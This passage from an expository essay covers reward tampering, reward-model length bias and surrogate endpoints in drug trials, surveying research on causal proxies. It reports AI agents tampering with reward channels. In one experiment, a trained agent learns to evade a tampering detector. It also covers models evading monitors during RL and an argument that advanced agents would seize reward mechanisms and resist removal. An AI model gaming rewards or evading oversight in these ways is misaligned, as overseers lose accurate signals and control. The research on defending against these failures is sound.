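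History-based rewards are the one remedy that doesn't remove an arrow from this path. The reward function receives the whole record of actions and observations, so it can withhold reward from an agent that visited the tile with the fakes. In the gridworld, it could give reward only if the robot takes one step up, pushes the diamond to the right, and stops. Such a function exists whenever some fixed rule for choosing actions reliably does the task. But a designer who knows the right moves in that much detail could program them directly. A practical function would have to detect success without prescribing the route, which is hard when the agent can affect the evidence. History-based rewards also can't prevent reward-function tampering by themselves, because the original function can't punish the agent once the agent has replaced it.

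Belief-based rewards replace the arrow from observation to reward with one from the agent's beliefs to reward. To plan, an agent needs a model that predicts what it will see, and this model includes a summary of the likely state of the world. The robot in the gridworld starts with a clear view and can restore it later. To predict what it would see then, it has to keep track of where the real diamond is. A reward function that uses this part of the model can base the reward on the real diamond instead of the pictures.

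This gives the agent a new way to tamper, by changing the model that produces its beliefs. One model might represent 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switched between them, the same reward function would reward the opposite behaviour. As with reward parameters, the agent can either consider such changes and try to prevent them, or ignore them and have no reason to influence the model. The second approach requires a private model and a fixed reward function. The reward function must also interpret the beliefs correctly, and the agent's observations must sometimes reveal whether it has done the task.

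Everitt and colleagues say that preventing tampering does not make the reward correct. The rock-gathering robot protects its reward function perfectly but does worse than the robot that tampers. An agent can also exploit a mistake in an untouched reward function by finding states that the designer never meant to reward. The remedies may therefore block only some bypasses.

The measuring instrument may also be a person. *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* (Ward, Everitt and colleagues) considers a system that recommends content and is rewarded for engagement. The user's mood and preferences lie on a causal path from the recommendation to the reward, so the system may gain by changing them. Penalizing the system for its effect on preferences could give it a reason to stop the user from developing new interests. A path-specific objective instead excludes any gain that comes through the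 user's preferences. The system then has no reason to change them or to keep them fixed, although it may still change them by accident and trap the user in an echo chamber.

### The display and the camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an agent which learns its goal from reward can't tell the reward signal from what it stands for. Imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the display, and a computer passes the number to the agent as its reward. The agent can form at least two hypotheses. The distal hypothesis is that reward depends on the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis is that it depends on the number that reaches the camera. If nobody has ever blocked the camera, all past data fit both hypotheses.

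The agent can test the proximal hypothesis, that its reward depends on what the camera records, by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens. Suppose it normally gets 0.6 per step and has 10,000 steps left. If the hypothesis is true, the paper adds 0.4 per step, or about 4,000 in total. An agent that gives the hypothesis a probability of only 1% therefore expects to gain about 40 from the test, and it loses at most 0.6 if the test wastes one step. The result will support the hypothesis, because the computer does take its number from the camera. The agent then has a reason to keep the paper in place and to stop anyone from removing it.

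Better training data wouldn't remove the ambiguity. Whatever the designers reward, they have to send the reward somehow, so the data will always also fit the hypothesis that the goal is the sending of the reward. Direct learning avoids this problem only because its designer specifies in advance the formula that relates the user's data to the intended reward.

Cohen and colleagues argue that this follows from a few assumptions. The agent must be able to think of the proximal hypothesis and must not start out almost certain that the distal one is right. It must also plan under uncertainty, expect to lose little by running the test, and be able to reach the camera. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a popular version of the argument in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter say that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably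 be incompatible with humanity's survival. That goes well beyond the claim that the agent would tamper, since it also requires the agent to defeat everyone who tries to stop it.

### Do trained agents pursue reward at all?

All of this assumes an agent that chooses its actions to get reward. The AI researcher Alex Turner has argued that reinforcement learning needn't produce such an agent. In the methods he had in mind, the reward is a number the training algorithm uses to set how strongly an update reinforces whatever led to an action. If a robot gets a reward each time it puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its habits of noticing, picking up and binning rubbish, without requiring it to care about the reward.

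On this view, a robot that has never pressed its own reward button has not developed a habit of pressing it. If the robot later understands what the button does, it may even have a reason to leave it alone, because pressing it would turn it into a robot that presses the button and leaves the rubbish on the floor. Similarly, people can know that a drug would be extremely pleasurable and avoid it because of what they would become.

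The writer gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, as *When is reward ever the optimization target* recounts. Turner's argument was about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy without building a model of the world to plan with. But an agent that searches through possible plans and picks the one with the highest predicted reward could tamper the first time it saw the chance, even if it had never been rewarded for tampering. Cohen and colleagues have this kind of agent in mind.

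Another response is that language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning starts. Turner had doubted that an agent would think about reward early enough for training to strengthen those thoughts, but he later accepted that this part of the argument doesn't work for language models. He still predicts that ordinary training won't make a model put reward above doing the task.

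*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) takes the opposite view and calls tampering the uniquely "correct" way for an AI to generalize from its rewards. It compares the AI to a bear that gets fish from a trainer for doing as it is told. Once the bear is strong enough, it can get more fish by taking them than by obeying. Similarly, an AI that had no opportunity to tamper during training might later come to see its past rewards as the output of a mechanism it could control. The AI would be right to predict that seizing the mechanism would produce a high reward, but Turner argues that an agent can make this prediction without acting on it.

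The dispute is mainly about agents that have never tampered. If tampering is rewarded during training, even by accident, reinforcement can make it more frequent, whatever the agent cares about. Turner also accepts this, and advises keeping the reward button out of reach early in training. Some language models have shown weak forms of tampering in tests that researchers set up to allow it.

### Testing the idea with blocks and apples

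Most simulated environments deliver the reward through a channel the agent can't touch, so researchers can't use them to test whether an agent would tamper with it. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built a 3D world without such a channel. It stores the reward as the distance between two blocks on the floor, a base block and an offset block. The supervisor sets the reward by moving the offset block, and the agent reads it from the blocks' positions. If the agent pushes the offset block, the reward is wrong until the supervisor sets the next one, but if it pushes the base block, every later reward is wrong as well.

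Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, used this world to test a remedy based on approval. A supervisor rates how good each action is, including its long-term consequences, and the agent tries to take the highest-rated action at each step, so it has no reason to set up a chance to tamper later. *MONA* (2025) uses the path test to prove a similar result for its own one-step method. Its agent has a control incentive on the state and rewards that immediately follow its action but not on later ones, while an ordinary agent has one on all of them.

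An approval agent can still tamper when a single action is enough to do it. Decoupling is meant to prevent this. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other, and the training algorithm uses the rating to update only the rated action. This removes the link between taking a tampering action and getting a better rating for that action.

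Suppose the supervisor rates working at 1 and tampering at 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating comes in. An agent that gets ratings for what it does will see 1 for working and 10 for tampering. If a decoupled agent tampers half the time, its ratings are too high by 5 on average, whichever action it asks about. Working then averages 6 and tampering averages 5, so training favours working by 1, the same margin as without tampering.

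Uesato and colleagues prove that this holds in general if tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every action. A policy-gradient update multiplies the rating by a term that depends on the action the agent asked about and averages zero. The error from tampering depends only on the action the agent carried out. Because the agent draws the two actions independently, the product of the term and the error also averages zero, so the error drops out of the expected update.

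They think the assumption is too strong for many real settings, because an agent might find an action that raises ratings only for that action, such as persuading the supervisor that persuasion is good. Suppose, in the example, that tampering adds 10 only to ratings of tampering, and that the agent tampers with probability p. Tampering then gets an average rating of 10p and working gets 1, so training favours tampering when p is above 10% and working when p is below 10%. This fits their suggestion that decoupling may protect an agent as long as such actions are rare.

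In the main experiment, an agent has limited time to collect apples. Small apples are worth 1, and a large one worth 10 lies behind a door that the agent can unlock. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the reward the agent read ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
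| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with a secure reward channel gained nothing by disturbing the blocks, so its 6% rate is a rough estimate of how often agents disturb them by accident. The policy-gradient version of decoupled approval matched this rate, though approval alone had already removed most of the tampering. The approval agents gathered apples as intended until they came across a block, then threw it to get a high reading and went back to the apples.

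The detector did worse than no detector, at least by this count. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to recognize tampering, penalized the agent according to the network's estimate, and ended the episode when the estimate passed 50%. The detector caught every episode in which a standard agent, not trained against it, tampered. The agent that was trained against it learned to spin between the blocks and move each a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without ending the episode. The detector was an effect proxy for honest behaviour, and it stopped working once an agent was trained against it.

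These results are good evidence that removing an arrow can change what a neural network learns. They average only two training runs per agent, but the rates for the approval agents varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs. A bigger limitation is that the supervisor was a network already trained on the task with a secure reward. The experiment therefore relied on accurate ratings of each action's long-term consequences. People would find it hard to give such ratings for actions the agent never carried out.

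### Rewards from a model's internal features

Some recent methods take the reward from inside a language model. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) does this to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model makes up. It uses probes, small networks that read a larger network's internal activity. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labelled claims as supported or false, and the probes learned to predict these labels from the activity of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. The researchers then trained a copy of Gemma to retract or correct its doubtful claims, basing the rewards largely on the probes' scores.

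During this training, the probes read the activity of the original, frozen model as it processed the new model's text. This removes the direct causal arrow from the new model's internal activity to the probes, so the new model can affect them only through its text. If the probes had read the new model instead, an update could have raised the reward by changing its internal activity while leaving its claims just as false. The new model could still learn to write false corrections that the probes score highly, so the probes remain an effect proxy with a possible bypass.

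The resulting system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, and each reward cost about a ninetieth as much as one from the Gemini grader. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims initially. The rest came from corrections it made when the probes flagged a claim. Placing those corrections in the text as it wrote accounted for 35 of these points. The full system also picked the best of 32 attempts at each correction. The result supports using internal features as a cheap and useful signal, but it doesn't show how much more training the probes could withstand.

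*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) lists other methods of this kind, including one in which a model's score for its own answer guides its training. If the score comes from the same weights that are being trained, each update can change how the model scores answers as well as the answers themselves. Ward and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about feedback from people who inspect a model's internals. Training on that feedback changes the internals, and the inspectors' interpretation lies on a causal path to reward, so the model may gain by obscuring what it is doing. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) finds that models can learn to evade imperfect monitors during training, so a penalty must be strong enough to discourage bad behaviour but not so strong that it encourages evasion.

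## What happens to a proxy that only shares a cause with the outcome?

A barometer reading predicts the weather because air pressure drives both, but the reading has no effect on the weather. Someone who waits for a high reading before going for a walk will usually get sunshine, but pushing the needle up by hand won't improve the weather. Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a small test of whether standard learning algorithms can distinguish waiting for a high reading from forcing one.

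### The dog and the barometer

A dog has to decide when to go for a walk and whether to wear its coat. It can't see the air pressure, which is equally likely to be high or low in each period, but it can see a barometer that is right 90% of the time. High pressure brings sun in the next period 90% of the time, and low pressure brings rain 90% of the time. The dog can leave with a coat, leave without one, wait, or press a button that makes the next reading high whatever the pressure. Waiting and pressing are each worth −1. A walk without a coat is worth 8 in sun and −8 in rain. A walk with a coat is worth 4 in rain and −8 in sun.

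After an honest high reading the chance of sun is 82%, so leaving without a coat earns 5.12 on average. After a low reading, the dog's main options have these average values, ignoring a small discount on later rewards:

- Leaving with the coat earns 1.84.
- Waiting for an honest high reading takes two periods on average, so it earns 5.12 − 2 = 3.12.
- Pressing the button and leaving without a coat earns −1, because the press costs 1 and the chance of sun is only 50%.

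Ashton trained two algorithms on this problem ten times each. DQN pressed the button after low readings in all ten runs and earned 2.05 on average. A2C, an actor–critic method, never learned to press it, waited for a high reading in all ten runs, and earned 4.15. When the dog could see the pressure itself, DQN also learned to wait and earned 5.39, so the problem wasn't too hard for it. The barometer passes Garrabrant's sampling test because waiting for a high reading is a form of selection, but it is still useless as a target because pressing the button is an intervention.

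In a second version, the pressure had a 75% chance of staying the same from one period to the next. This makes pressing worse, because when the reading is low, the next period's pressure will probably be low too. The chance of sun after a press falls to about a third. DQN still learned to press in every run, and its average reward fell to 0.87. A2C earned 3.58 by following the barometer, except that it waited when the reading was low and the current weather was fine.

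Ashton hypothesizes that DQN confuses genuine and faked readings. It stores past experience and learns from random batches of it, but the record of each reading doesn't include whether the dog had just pressed the button. The network therefore gives all high readings the same value. Suppose three quarters of the high readings in memory are genuine. A high reading then appears to be worth 0.75 × 5.12 = 3.84. Subtracting the penalty of 1 for pressing the button leaves 2.84, which is more than the 1.84 from wearing the coat. Pressing also looks better than waiting, because it always produces a high reading and waiting does so only half the time.

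A2C learns only from the policy it is currently following, and Ashton suggests that this policy carries the missing information about what the dog did. Another possible reason is that A2C is usually set up to credit an action with the rewards from several following steps, so a wet walk counts against the earlier press. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the two algorithms differ in all these ways.

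It is also a toy test, with default settings and small networks that have no memory. Telling the dog whether it had just pressed the button would probably fix DQN. The dog was rewarded for the walk itself, so its mistake reduced its reward. If a designer had rewarded it for high readings instead, pressing the button would have been the right behavior, and a good learner would have learned it. A2C's success therefore doesn't mean a better algorithm protects a designer who rewards a common-cause proxy.

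### How reward models came to like length

In chatbot training, answer length can be a proxy that only shares a cause with quality. Informative answers tend to be both good and long, so a reward model may learn to give high scores to long answers. If it does, the language model can always raise its score by writing more words, even if they add no information.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much this mattered in open systems. They trained Llama-7B models on three sets of preferences: people's choices between answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and automatically generated preferences about dialogue (RLCD). Reinforcement learning raised the average response length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

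"A Long Way to Go" separated the effect of length from other effects by sorting answers into bands 20 tokens wide and measuring how much the reward rose within each band. The increases within bands made up 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 53% on Stack and 27% on RLCD. The rest of the gain came from a shift to longer answers.

The preference data favoured length only mildly. The longer answer won 56% of the comparisons on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. But among eight answers to the same prompt, the reward model's score correlated with length at 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. When the reward models were confident about a training example, they usually favoured the longer answer, including when they were wrong. They seem to have learned a stronger preference for length than the data contained because the pattern was easy to learn.

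The size of the bias varies widely. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports rank correlations between length and reward of 0.18 to 0.39 for three reward models on another dataset. The paper's fix, training a separate component to absorb the bias, lowered the highest correlation to 0.24. All these models are old and small by current standards, so the figures are better evidence of how the bias arises than of how large it is now.

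### Is it safe to select for length?

When length and quality only share a cause, such as informativeness, selecting for length can still improve quality. If the answers in the pool differ in informativeness, picking the longest ones also picks the more informative ones. Selecting for length fails to improve quality if informativeness hardly varies. For example, eight answers from one model to one question may differ in length mainly because some ramble. Gao and colleagues argue that selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better, but this doesn't follow from the causal graph alone. They also say that the effect should look like ordinary shrinkage in their experiments, which would mean that quality still rises, but by less than the proxy score suggests.

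Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight answers from the starting model, and they also trained models with length as the only reward. This reward peaked at a target length and fell beyond it. The table shows how often language-model judges, standing in for people, preferred each method's answers to the starting model's, with the average length in tokens in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
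|---|---|---|---|
| Longest of eight | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |
| Trained on length, with KL penalty | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Trained on length, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Trained on the usual reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |

Selecting for length clearly helped only on Stack. It made little difference on the other two datasets, as we would expect if the longer answers in the pool were no more informative than the shorter ones. This agrees with what Gao and colleagues say about selection, and with the claim that selection is safe only in the sense that it did no clear harm.

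Training on length worked better than selecting for it on WebGPT and RLCD, which is surprising if intervening on a common-cause proxy is riskier than selecting on it. Singhal and colleagues think the KL penalty explains this result. Repetitive padding would take the model far from its starting point, so the penalty discourages padding and may push the model towards longer answers that are also more descriptive. If so, training raises the shared cause. Without the penalty, training's advantage over selection disappeared on RLCD but only shrank from eight points to five on WebGPT. On both datasets, training with the penalty produced shorter answers than selection did, so any preference the judges may have for long answers can't explain its advantage.

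A common-cause proxy can survive some intervention if the easiest way to raise it is to raise the shared cause. Whether that is the easiest way depends on what other ways are available and how hard each one is, and we can't learn either from a correlation between length and quality.

### Which graph does length belong to?

It may not be possible to tell from preference data whether people like length for its own sake. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compares two causal graphs. Both include a "contextual signal", which is how well each answer meets the needs of the prompt, and an "artifact", which is a feature such as length or bold type that doesn't depend on the prompt. The signal affects which answer people prefer in both graphs, but the artifact affects it in only one.

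If the signal and the artifact always rise together, the data can't distinguish these graphs. For example, if the two are always equal, a reward model that gives the signal a weight of 2 and ignores the artifact makes the same predictions as one that gives each a weight of 1. Under optimization, a policy can learn to raise the artifact alone, and only the second model rewards that change. With a weaker correlation, enough data could separate the graphs, but a reward model may still learn to rely on the artifact because it predicts well. If the winning answer is longer in 80% of comparisons, a reward model can be right 80% of the time by counting tokens.

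In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi conclude that a model that learns without taking the causal structure into account can end up with a proxy that diverges from the goal. They distinguish three structures, each with a goal, a proxy, and the covariates from which the model learns. Some also have hidden variables. The classic structure is confounding, as in the barometer problem, where air pressure is the confounder. They introduce a second structure, "mirror confounding", and adapt a third, "cascading", from earlier work. The abstract names these two but doesn't specify their causal arrows.

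It helps to separate covariates from the proxy. In chatbot training, quality is the goal, approval is the proxy, and length is a covariate. Approval can be an effect of quality even if length only shares a cause with quality. A reward model that relies on length therefore uses a common-cause proxy as part of an effect proxy.

Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, draws a graph that starts from the policy. The policy's response determines surface features such as length and formatting, and these raise the predicted reward, so they are a bypass in this graph. Fokoué proposes estimating the effect of real quality by randomly assigning templates that fix the format of a response. The estimate is valid only if the templates affect people's preferences through quality alone, which is doubtful because a template changes the format directly. The experiment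 would be better at measuring how much people care about format.

### Four repairs

Several research groups have tried to train reward models that ignore features like length. Two of the methods change the training data.

RRM assumes the graph with a contextual signal and an artifact, and tries to remove the arrow from the artifact to the preference. Liu and colleagues add comparisons that use answers borrowed from other prompts. An answer that belongs to the prompt beats one that doesn't, and two answers that don't belong tie. A winning answer full of bold type therefore loses when it is compared with an answer that belongs to a different prompt, so bold type predicts the winner less well. After dropping most of the examples that the ordinary reward model already handled well, they had 2.4 million comparisons, up from 700,000.

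The paper proves that no arrow from the artifact remains after this training, but the proof relies on the added examples. The original comparisons, and any bias they had, are still in the data, so it is safer to say that the method dilutes the artifact's influence.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called CROME. Its causal graph divides an answer's features into causal attributes, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and spurious ones, and assumes that the true reward depends only on the question and the causal attributes. A language model lists the causal attributes and rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of those attributes, which produces pairs in which the better answer is known. CROME also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them as ties.

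CROME's theoretical guarantee assumes that no spurious attribute is an effect of a causal one, so it doesn't cover cases where making an answer more informative also makes it longer. The pairs labeled as ties are meant to help with these cases in practice. If a rewrite makes an answer both clearer and longer, putting the two versions under an unrelated question and labeling them a tie teaches the reward model not to reward the extra length by itself.

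The other two methods change how the reward model learns. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) present CausalRM in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. In their graph, the prompt and response contain causal and non-causal factors, and an ordinary reward model lets both affect the reward. CausalRM splits the network's internal summary of the text into two parts and calculates the reward from the "causal" part alone. A second predictor predicts people's preferences from the other part, and training changes that part until the predictions fail. A third component is trained to rebuild the original summary from both parts, which keeps the network from discarding information.

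This procedure doesn't distinguish causes from correlates. If length predicts people's preferences, the training objective favors encoding length in the "causal" part. CausalRM nevertheless resisted a shortcut that Yang and colleagues planted by adding a stock opening phrase to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. On dialogue tests where the phrase appeared at random, an ordinary reward model lost 11.4 percentage points of accuracy and CausalRM lost 1.7. One likely reason is a penalty that limits how much information the causal part can hold, since InfoRM, an earlier method with a similar penalty, lost only 4.0 points.

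Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) present CARP, a reward-modeling method, in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. They assume a causal graph in which the intention behind a prompt and a set of unrelated artifacts together produce the response. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical summary of the prompt from the response, using four responses to each prompt so that their quirks tend to cancel out. A large reconstruction error suggests that the response has strayed from the prompt. The trained reward is in effect the ordinary reward minus a multiple of this error.

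The decoder ranked an original answer above a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. It did no better than chance at telling preferred answers from rejected ones, so it does not measure what people like. The assumption that artifacts are independent of the prompt is also too simple for length, because a request for an essay calls for a long answer.

### Accuracy and optimization

All four repairs improve accuracy on test comparisons, but the evidence from optimization is more mixed. The table compares each method with an ordinary reward model. The data and judges differ between rows, so the figures don't show which method works best.

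| Method | Accuracy, ordinary → repaired | Optimization test | Result, ordinary → repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | 80.6% → 84.2% | Best-of-64 | Length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4: 40.5% → 62.8% |
| CROME | 81.2% → 87.8% | Best-of-32 | Won 44.8% of direct comparisons, lost 21.9% |
| CausalRM | 67.9% → 70.1% | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | Correct answers: 67.8% → 74.0% |
| CARP | 83.2% → 86.8% | Best-of-8 | Length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4: 48.3% → 49.9% |

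RRM's advantage grew with optimization pressure, from 11 points at best-of-8 to 22 points at best-of-64. The answers it picked averaged 1,770 characters in both cases, compared with about 3,000 for the ordinary reward model. Liu and colleagues also trained a separate policy on answer pairs labelled by each reward model. RRM raised the length-adjusted win rate from 33.5% to 52.5%, but the unadjusted rate only from 41.1% to 43.3%. The adjustment discounts wins that come from length, so the size of RRM's gain depends heavily on how much credit long answers deserve.

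CROME's advantage didn't grow in the same way. Excluding ties, it won about two thirds of the comparisons with the ordinary reward model at every n from 4 to 32. CARP's gain was small, and its unadjusted win rate was identical to the ordinary reward model's.

Best-of-n is a weak test of these repairs. CARP's test applied about 1.2 nats of KL divergence, CROME's 2.5 and RRM's 3.2, compared with 10 in the largest experiment by Gao and colleagues. Best-of-n also only selects among the policy's outputs, so the policy cannot learn new ways of raising a spurious feature.

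The CausalRM experiment is more informative because the policy kept writing new answers during training and the mathematics problems had known solutions. Accuracy fell to varying degrees during training with the ordinary reward model and the other baselines, but with CausalRM it kept moving in the same direction as the predicted reward. The ordinary reward models in this experiment tended to prefer shorter solutions, so a length bias doesn't always favour long answers.

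The same experiment shows that reward models with similar benchmark accuracy can produce policies that perform very differently. InfoRM picked the better solution in 66.1% of comparisons, less than two percentage points below the ordinary reward model. But the policy trained on InfoRM solved 48.0% of the problems, compared with 67.8% for the policy trained on the ordinary model and 66.9% before reinforcement learning.

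### Causes of approval and causes of quality

Calling a feature spurious can mean either that it doesn't cause approval or that it doesn't cause quality. If raters like long answers for their own sake, length causes approval, so a reward model that ignores length will predict approval less well but may still be a better target for optimization.

Singhal and colleagues balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in the Stack data. The reward model's accuracy fell from 70% to 62%, but judges preferred the policy trained on it to the standard one 57% of the time, and its answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257. On WebGPT, the same change lowered accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance, which suggests that the reward model had learned little besides length from that dataset.

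Even a perfect correction for length leaves approval as an effect of quality that also has other causes. Suppose people give higher ratings to answers that sound confident. A policy can then raise approval directly by sounding more confident, without making its answers more accurate. In the earlier formula for an effect proxy, ΔM = 0.8ΔG + direct, removing length makes the direct term smaller but leaves the part due to confidence.

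These repairs can fail in different ways. RRM treats a feature as an artifact only if it doesn't depend on the prompt, so flattery tailored to the user's stated opinion can pass as a contextual signal. CROME depends on a language model's list of what makes an answer good. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that CARP can reward a false answer that stays on topic. It can also penalize a proper refusal of a harmful request because the refusal looks off-topic. Lu and colleagues therefore switch the signal off in extreme cases, but the larger CARP model still scored 88.2% on safety comparisons, below the ordinary model's 89.7%.

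Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. People approved because the hand appeared to grip the ball, so a method that keeps only the causes of approval would have kept that appearance.

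## What do drug trials show about surrogate endpoints?

RRM, CROME and the other repairs to reward models rely on causal graphs that researchers assumed. Medical researchers can often test theirs by giving a drug to thousands of randomly chosen patients and counting heart attacks.

Waiting for heart attacks takes years, so many trials use a surrogate endpoint instead. *Hard, harder, hardest* (Wolfson and Henn, 2014) describes this as an outcome, often a blood test, that researchers can measure fairly soon after treatment and that reliably predicts the treatment's effect on patients. The surrogate is the proxy M, the patient's health is the goal G, and the drug is the lever. Researchers randomize only the drug, so a trial shows how one lever affects M and G, but not how setting M directly, do(M = m), would affect G.

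### Genes as natural experiments

People with high levels of HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks. They also tend to be slimmer and to exercise more, so the correlation doesn't show that HDL protects them. Mendelian randomization avoids this problem by using inherited gene variants. Chance determines which of a parent's two copies of a gene a child inherits, before diet or exercise can have any influence. If a variant raises a biomarker, its carriers should have fewer heart attacks if the biomarker prevents them. Dividing the variant's effect on the disease by its effect on the biomarker gives the effect of one unit of the biomarker on the disease.

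The method works only if carriers and non-carriers are otherwise alike, including in ancestry. The variant must also affect the disease only through the biomarker. This is the no-side-effects condition for a cause proxy, applied to a gene.

*Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* (Voight et al., 2012) examined a genetic variant that raises HDL and barely changes other blood fats, comparing about 21,000 people who had had heart attacks with 95,000 who hadn't. The ordinary correlation between HDL and heart attacks predicted a 13% lower risk for carriers, but their risk was about the same as non-carriers'. In a similar test of LDL cholesterol, variants that raised it by one standard deviation roughly doubled the odds of a heart attack, whereas the ordinary correlation predicted an increase of about 50%. The genetic effect may be larger because LDL does its damage over a lifetime.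 LDL therefore looks like a cause proxy and HDL like a common-cause proxy.

### Four drugs

The table compares four large trials. Each drug improved its surrogate.

| Drug | Patients | Change in the surrogate | Outcome without the drug → with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolocumab | 12,257 | LDL fell by more than half | Patients with a heart attack, stroke or coronary death: 443 → 336 |
| Dalcetrapib | 15,871 | HDL rose by 31–40% | Patients with a cardiovascular event: 8.0% → 8.3% |
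| Encainide or flecainide | 1,498 | At least 80% fewer extra heartbeats | Deaths: 26 → 63 |
| Torcetrapib | 15,067 | HDL rose by 72%, LDL fell by 25% | Deaths: 59 → 93 |

The patients in the evolocumab trial had narrowed arteries or diabetes but no previous heart attack or stroke, according to the American College of Cardiology's *VESALIUS-CV* (2025). The American College of Cardiology's *Effect of Evolocumab in Patients at High Cardiovascular Risk* (2025) reports a hazard ratio (the rate of events on the drug divided by the rate on placebo) of 0.75 over about four and a half years. Evolocumab helps the liver remove LDL from the blood, while statins lower LDL by slowing the liver's production of cholesterol. Pooled statin trials also show a benefit, with about 22% fewer major cardiovascular events for each mmol/L that LDL falls. When drugs with different mechanisms all help, their shared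 effect on LDL is a more likely explanation than a separate beneficial side effect of each drug.

Dalcetrapib raised HDL and left LDL almost unchanged, so its trial, dal-OUTCOMES, was a fairly clean test of whether raising HDL helps patients. The trial found no benefit, and neither did a trial of niacin, a vitamin that also raises HDL, in more than 25,000 people already taking statins.

Encainide and flecainide suppress extra heartbeats, which are common after a heart attack. Patients with many of them are more likely to die suddenly, and doctors had been prescribing the drugs to try to prevent those deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the drugs in patients whose extra beats had already responded to a drug. After ten months, about 8% of the patients on the drugs had died, compared with 3.5% on placebo. The extra beats may be mostly a sign of a scarred heart, which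 would make them a common-cause proxy. But suppressing a harmless sign would not have changed the death rate, so the drugs must also have harmed patients in some other way, probably by causing more dangerous rhythms.

Torcetrapib is the most instructive of the four because one of its two surrogates, LDL, was a real cause. Patients' LDL fell by roughly 0.5 mmol/L, which at the statin rate should have reduced cardiovascular events to about 0.78^0.5 = 0.88 times the usual number. Instead, events rose to 1.25 times that number. If the statin rate applies, the drug's other effects multiplied the risk by 1.25/0.88, or about 1.4. Torcetrapib raised blood pressure by about 5 mmHg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. These effects belong to the "side" term in the formula for a cause proxy, and here they outweighed the benefit of lower LDL.

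Anacetrapib blocks the same enzyme as torcetrapib but has little effect on blood pressure. In a trial of about 30,000 people, it reduced major coronary events by 9%, roughly what its effect on LDL and similar particles would predict. It also doubled HDL, but that seems to have added little benefit. Evolocumab, torcetrapib and anacetrapib all lowered LDL, so LDL's causal position wasn't enough to predict which of them would help.

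### A cause that didn't respond as expected

Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is an LDL-like particle with an extra protein attached. People's levels of it are mostly inherited. *Five Trials, Five Different Questions* (Moreira, Peres Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mendelian randomization has consistently supported Lp(a) as a cause of heart disease. It cites a genetic estimate that each Lp(a) particle does 6.6 times as much damage to the arteries as an LDL particle.

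In November 2026, researchers reported the first large outcome trial of a drug designed to lower Lp(a). The drug, pelacarsen, reduces the body's production of the particle. *Lp(a) HORIZON Shows Pelacarsen Lowers Lp(a) 78% But Not Cardiovascular Events* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the trial had 8,322 patients with heart or artery disease and high Lp(a). After 12 months, Lp(a) had fallen by 78.4% on the drug and 3.2% on placebo, but the hazard ratio for major cardiovascular events was 1.02. Steven Nissen, who led the trial, told CNN that "it wasn't a near miss" (*A promising drug for an inherited heart risk flops, stunning doctors*, 2026). Novartis has abandoned the drug.

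About 12% of patients in each group, roughly 1,000 people in all, had an event. With that many events, chance could shift the hazard ratio by about 13% in either direction. A large benefit over five years is therefore very unlikely, but the trial could have missed a 5% reduction.

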